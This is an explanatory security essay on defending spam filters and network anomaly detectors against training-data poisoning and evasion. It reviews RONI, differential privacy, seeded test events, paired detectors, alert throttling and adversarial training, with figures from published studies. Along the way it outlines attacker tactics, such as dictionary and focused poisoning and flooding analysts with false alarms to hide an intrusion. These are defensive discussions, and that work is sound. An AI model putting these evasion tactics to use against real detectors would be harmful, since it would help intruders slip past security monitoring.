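In the first test of RONI, the researchers trained the filter on 20 messages and checked it on 50, repeating this with five different samples. They tried 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack. On average, each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced that number by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values catches every dictionary attack message and rejects no ordinary spam. However, RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam.

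Barreno and colleagues repeated the test in 2010 with larger samples and a cut-off based on the normal variation between messages. The table shows how much legitimate mail the filter labelled correctly when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000. The focused rows cover only the messages the attacker wanted to block.

| Attack | Attack messages rejected | Labelled correctly without RONI | Labelled correctly with RONI |
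|---|---|---|---|
| None | None sent | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, English dictionary | 100% | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, Usenet words | 100% | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, every possible word | 100% | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused attack, 10% of words guessed | 7% | 78% | 79% |
| Focused attack, 100% guessed | 25% | 0% | 21% |

RONI almost completely undid the dictionary attacks. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary training messages, which slightly reduced the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised. The focused attack still succeeded against about four-fifths of its targets when the attacker knew every word of the target message.

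The difference arises because RONI measures how a training message affects the classification of held-out mail. A dictionary message raises the spam score of nearly every word, so it affects any mail the defender holds out. A focused message is meant to get one future message misclassified, and that message probably has little in common with the held-out mail. If the attacker guesses more of the target's words, his messages overlap more with ordinary mail, and RONI catches more of them.

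A defender who can guess the target might do better by including similar messages in the held-out set. For example, someone expecting bids for a contract could add old bids, so that an attack on words common in bids would cause measurable harm. The defence would still miss attacks on messages the defender did not anticipate.

RONI is harder to use on an anomaly detector. The company would need labelled malicious events to measure how many the detector misses. With three samples for each event, it would also have to retrain about three million times a day to test all its traffic. It could test events in batches, but it would have to discard good events along with bad ones.

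RONI also relies on the attacker's data being separate items. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who insert a few items of their own from those who alter many existing items slightly. In the backbone experiments, the same measurements included both the attacker's chaff and other people's traffic, so a defender could not remove the chaff without losing genuine data. A method such as ANTIDOTE, which limits the influence of extreme measurements, suits that attack better.

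Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the poisoned messages and recalculating the filter's thresholds. Because the dictionary attack raises all scores, spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. With the new thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox. This defence would probably do little against a focused attack, because changing one message's score barely changes thresholds based on all mail.

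### Limiting what each source can teach

Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They cite Jagielski and colleagues, who showed that a general defence against subpopulation poisoning is impossible. They suggest reducing the risk with measures such as access controls, data checks, and provenance records, which show where each item came from and whether anyone has changed it.

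Access controls and provenance records can stop an attacker from secretly editing stored training data. They don't stop him from sending chaff or spam, which enters the data as an accurate record of what he sent. But provenance records let the company limit each sender's influence. In Kloft and Laskov's model, cutting an attacker's share of the data from 20% to 1% reduces the distance he can move the centre from 0.25 to 0.01 radii. If no account may supply more than 1%, the attacker needs 20 accounts to reach 20%. After discovering an attack, the company can also use the records to remove the attacker's data and retrain.

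Differential privacy limits the influence of each item mathematically. It adds carefully chosen randomness to training, so that adding one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where the defender chooses ε. For k poisoned items:

chance of missing the target after poisoning ≤ e^(kε) × chance before poisoning

Suppose the detector has a 10% chance of missing a particular login and ε is 0.1. One poisoned item can raise that chance to at most 11%, and ten can raise it to at most 27%. With 24 items the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. A smaller ε protects against more poisoned items but requires more randomness. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make the model less accurate.

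Another method needs no labels. As Vassilev and colleagues describe, Cretu and colleagues trained several models on different parts of a data set and used their votes to decide which network packets to remove. If only a few parts contain attack data, most of the models will not have learned to accept it. A patient attacker might evade this defence by spreading the attack data over all the parts.

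### Planting test events

The company can test for hidden patterns by sending the detector harmless imitations of attacks and checking whether it flags them. These seeded events show what the detector misses, which ordinary traffic can't do. If a share h of malicious patterns is hidden and the company chooses n patterns at random, then

chance of testing at least one hidden pattern = 1 − (1 − h)^n

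| Share of patterns hidden | Chance with 100 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

Random tests therefore work well against broad evasion but badly against an attack that hides one pattern in ten thousand. Testing for the most important events would help more. The company could list the 50 events it most fears missing, such as an administrator's login from an unknown machine, and test all 50 every day.

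The company should repeat the same tests after each retraining and look for patterns that the detector used to catch but now misses. A missed test alone is not enough to reveal an attack, because the detector normally misses 10% of malicious events. Out of 100 random tests, it would miss about 10 without any attack and about 11 if an attacker had hidden another 1% of patterns. The company must also keep the test events out of the training data, because training on a missed test could make the detector accept the real attack.

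Repeated tests of a detector can reveal poisoning, but they usually miss an intruder who disguises only his own event, because the disguise doesn't change the detector. A backdoor is almost as hard to find, since a test reveals it only if the test event contains the trigger.

Seeded alerts can also measure how well the analysts are coping. Adding 20 a day takes up less than 2% of the analysts' capacity. During a flood of 10,000 false alarms, analysts who pick alerts at random will open about two of the 20 seeded alerts.

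### Adding a second detector

An intruder who can deceive one detector may not deceive another. The benefit depends on how the company combines their verdicts. The table assumes two detectors with the company's usual error rates, which make independent errors:

| Rule | False alarms a day | Malicious events flagged, of 100 | To hide an event, the attacker must fool | To cause a false alarm, he must fool |
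|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | 1,999 | 99 | Both | Either |
| Flag only if both do | 1 | 81 | Either | Both |

The first rule protects against targeted misses but makes it easier to flood the analysts. The second does the opposite. The first also produces far more alerts than the analysts can examine, so the company would have to raise both detectors' thresholds. With the bell-shaped scores from the earlier example, halving each detector's false-positive rate would lower its detection rate to 86%. Together, the detectors would cause about 1,000 false alarms and catch 98 of the 100 malicious events, compared with 90 for a single detector at the original threshold.

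Real detectors rarely err so independently. Ahsan and Liu fooled four neural networks with the same padded messages, and Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning methods that attack several models at once. Some evidence suggests that a group of models helps anyway. Huang and colleagues report that Biggio and colleagues trained many spam filters on different samples of messages and features. The group did no better than a single filter on ordinary mail but was considerably more robust under attack.

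Detectors that use different kinds of data are more likely to err independently. An attacker who poisons a network detector with extra traffic doesn't automatically affect one that examines the files on each computer. Two neural networks trained on the same traffic give much less protection, even if their designs differ.

### Grouping and throttling alerts

A detector may be working as designed when it raises a flood of alerts, so repairing it doesn't always help. The company can instead limit how many alerts reach the analysts. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) uses a token bucket filter for this. The filter adds tokens to a bucket at a fixed rate until it is full, and each alert that passes uses one token. A short burst can use the saved tokens, but during a long flood, alerts pass only about as fast as new tokens are added.

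The test used a recorded flood of 587,482 packets in 80 seconds. A token bucket filter that added one token a second and held up to ten reduced the number of alerts from 300,299 to 109. The flood contained no known real attack, so the test did not measure whether a true alert would have passed the filter. If a true alert were as likely to pass as any other, its chance would have been about 1 in 2,800.

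An attacker can exploit alert throttling by triggering false alarms that use up the tokens just before the intrusion. If each type of alert has its own bucket, the false alarms must be of the same type as the alerts the intrusion will trigger. An anomaly detector often gives only a score, so all its alerts may share one bucket, and any strange but harmless traffic will use up the tokens.

In their 2008 paper, Tedesco and Aickelin tried to protect important alerts with an attack graph, a map of the network's known vulnerabilities and the steps an intruder could take through them. Each step had its own bucket, so a flood of alerts about one step did not crowd out alerts about the next. The system reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. But an attack graph contains only known vulnerabilities, so it helps little against new kinds of attack.

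The limits in these tests were also far too high for human analysts. A filter that passes two alerts a second would let through 172,800 a day, or 144 times what the company's analysts can examine. It would protect the computer's storage during a long flood, but the analysts would need a limit of about one alert every 72 seconds.

Grouping keeps a record of every alert by storing the first one with a count of its repetitions, so an operator sees one line that reads "repeated 10,000 times". Tedesco and Aickelin calculated that this would reduce 472 megabytes of alert data to 0.17, or to 0.75 if the system also stored the time of each alert. If the alerts are otherwise identical, their times are the only information that grouping can lose. Because an attacker can vary details such as the sender's address, Tedesco and Aickelin suggest storing those differences too.

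An attacker can defeat grouping by making his false alarms so different from one another that they don't form groups, and the flood continues. He can also make them resemble his real intrusion, so that the true alert joins their group. An analyst who opens 100 randomly chosen alerts from a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of finding the single true one. Broader groups make the first tactic harder but the second easier. Showing the analyst the most unusual alert in each group might help, unless the attacker can make the true one look typical. Muting alerts, as RADAMS does, has a similar weakness.

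In the attack by Ahsan and Liu, the false alarms come from devices the attacker controls. Combining all of a device's alerts into one case and investigating the device would make more sense than limiting how many alerts each device can raise. If the attacker had 500 devices and each were limited to ten alerts a day, the analysts would still receive 5,000 a day, more than the 2,880 that a team working at 120 an hour can examine. Combining the alerts would leave at most 500 cases, though each would take longer to examine.

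### Training on the attack

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, so the model learns to classify them properly. Vassilev and colleagues list it as one of three kinds of defence that have held up against test-time attacks, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and uses the most common result. Formal verification proves that no change within a given size can alter the classification. All three require more computation and tend to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The guarantees from smoothing and verification also cover only changes up to a certain size, so they might not apply to an attacker who pads a message heavily.

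Ahsan and Liu retrained their four detectors with 5, 10 or 25 padded messages for every 100 ordinary ones of the same protocol. The retrained detectors classified held-out padded messages correctly. For one detector, DCNNBiLSTM, overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, but the results for some types of attack changed dramatically. These are the figures for the version with 10 padded messages per 100:

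| Type of traffic | Named correctly before | Named correctly after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 51% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| SQL injection | 92% | 19% | 45% | 63% |
| Password attack | 14% | 89% | 90% | 44% |

Port scanning probes a machine to find out which services it offers, and SQL injection smuggles commands into a database. The overall accuracy hides these losses because about 71% of the test traffic was benign and the detector classified almost all of it correctly.

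The retrained detector still classified most of the affected traffic as hostile. It labelled nearly all port scans as a kind of denial-of-service attack, and about 73% of SQL injections as password attacks. As with Biswas's pruned detector, these errors would not count as misses in a system that only decides whether to raise an alert, but an automatic playbook might trigger the wrong response.

It is also unclear how much of the loss the padded messages caused. Before retraining, the detector labelled most password attacks as SQL injections. Afterwards it labelled SQL injections as password attacks, and the total number of correct labels across the two types barely changed. Perhaps it could never tell them apart, and any retraining might have reversed which label it favoured. Retraining without the padded messages would test this. The port-scanning loss is harder to explain this way, since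 it appeared in all three retrained versions. Another detector, Hybrid CNN-LSTM, fell to about 52% accuracy with even the smallest number of padded messages, perhaps because it used only 18 features.

Adversarial training carries an extra risk for an anomaly detector that learns only from benign events. To stop false alarms about strange but harmless traffic, the company would have to add such traffic to its examples of normal behaviour. This widens the range of events the detector accepts, which is what a poisoner wants. An attacker could cause false alarms until the company retrained the detector, and then hide an intrusion among similar events. The company should therefore repeat its tests with seeded malicious events before using the retrained detector.

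### What should an evaluation report?

An evaluation should report the false alarms and misses that the attack adds separately, with the number of events that could have produced each. It should compare verdicts on the same events with and without the attack. It should also test the defence when there is no attack, because the defence can still cause errors then. RONI, for example, rejects about 3% of ordinary messages even when nobody is attacking.

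Average results can show whether a defence works against an indiscriminate attack, but testing it against a targeted attack requires results for each chosen event, including the one where the defence does worst. The number of targets also matters, because an attack that fails against all 20 randomly chosen targets could still work on up to about 14% of such targets, at the 95% confidence level. The test attacker should know about the defence and try to get around it. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one.

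Finally, the evaluation should convert error rates into alerts per day and compare them with the number analysts can examine. Suppose a defence reduces the company's false-positive rate during an attack from 1.1% to 0.2%, removing about nine-tenths of the false alarms that the attack added. The detector would still raise about 2,090 alerts a day, and the analysts can examine only 1,200. If they picked alerts at random, they would see only about 52 of the 90 true ones.
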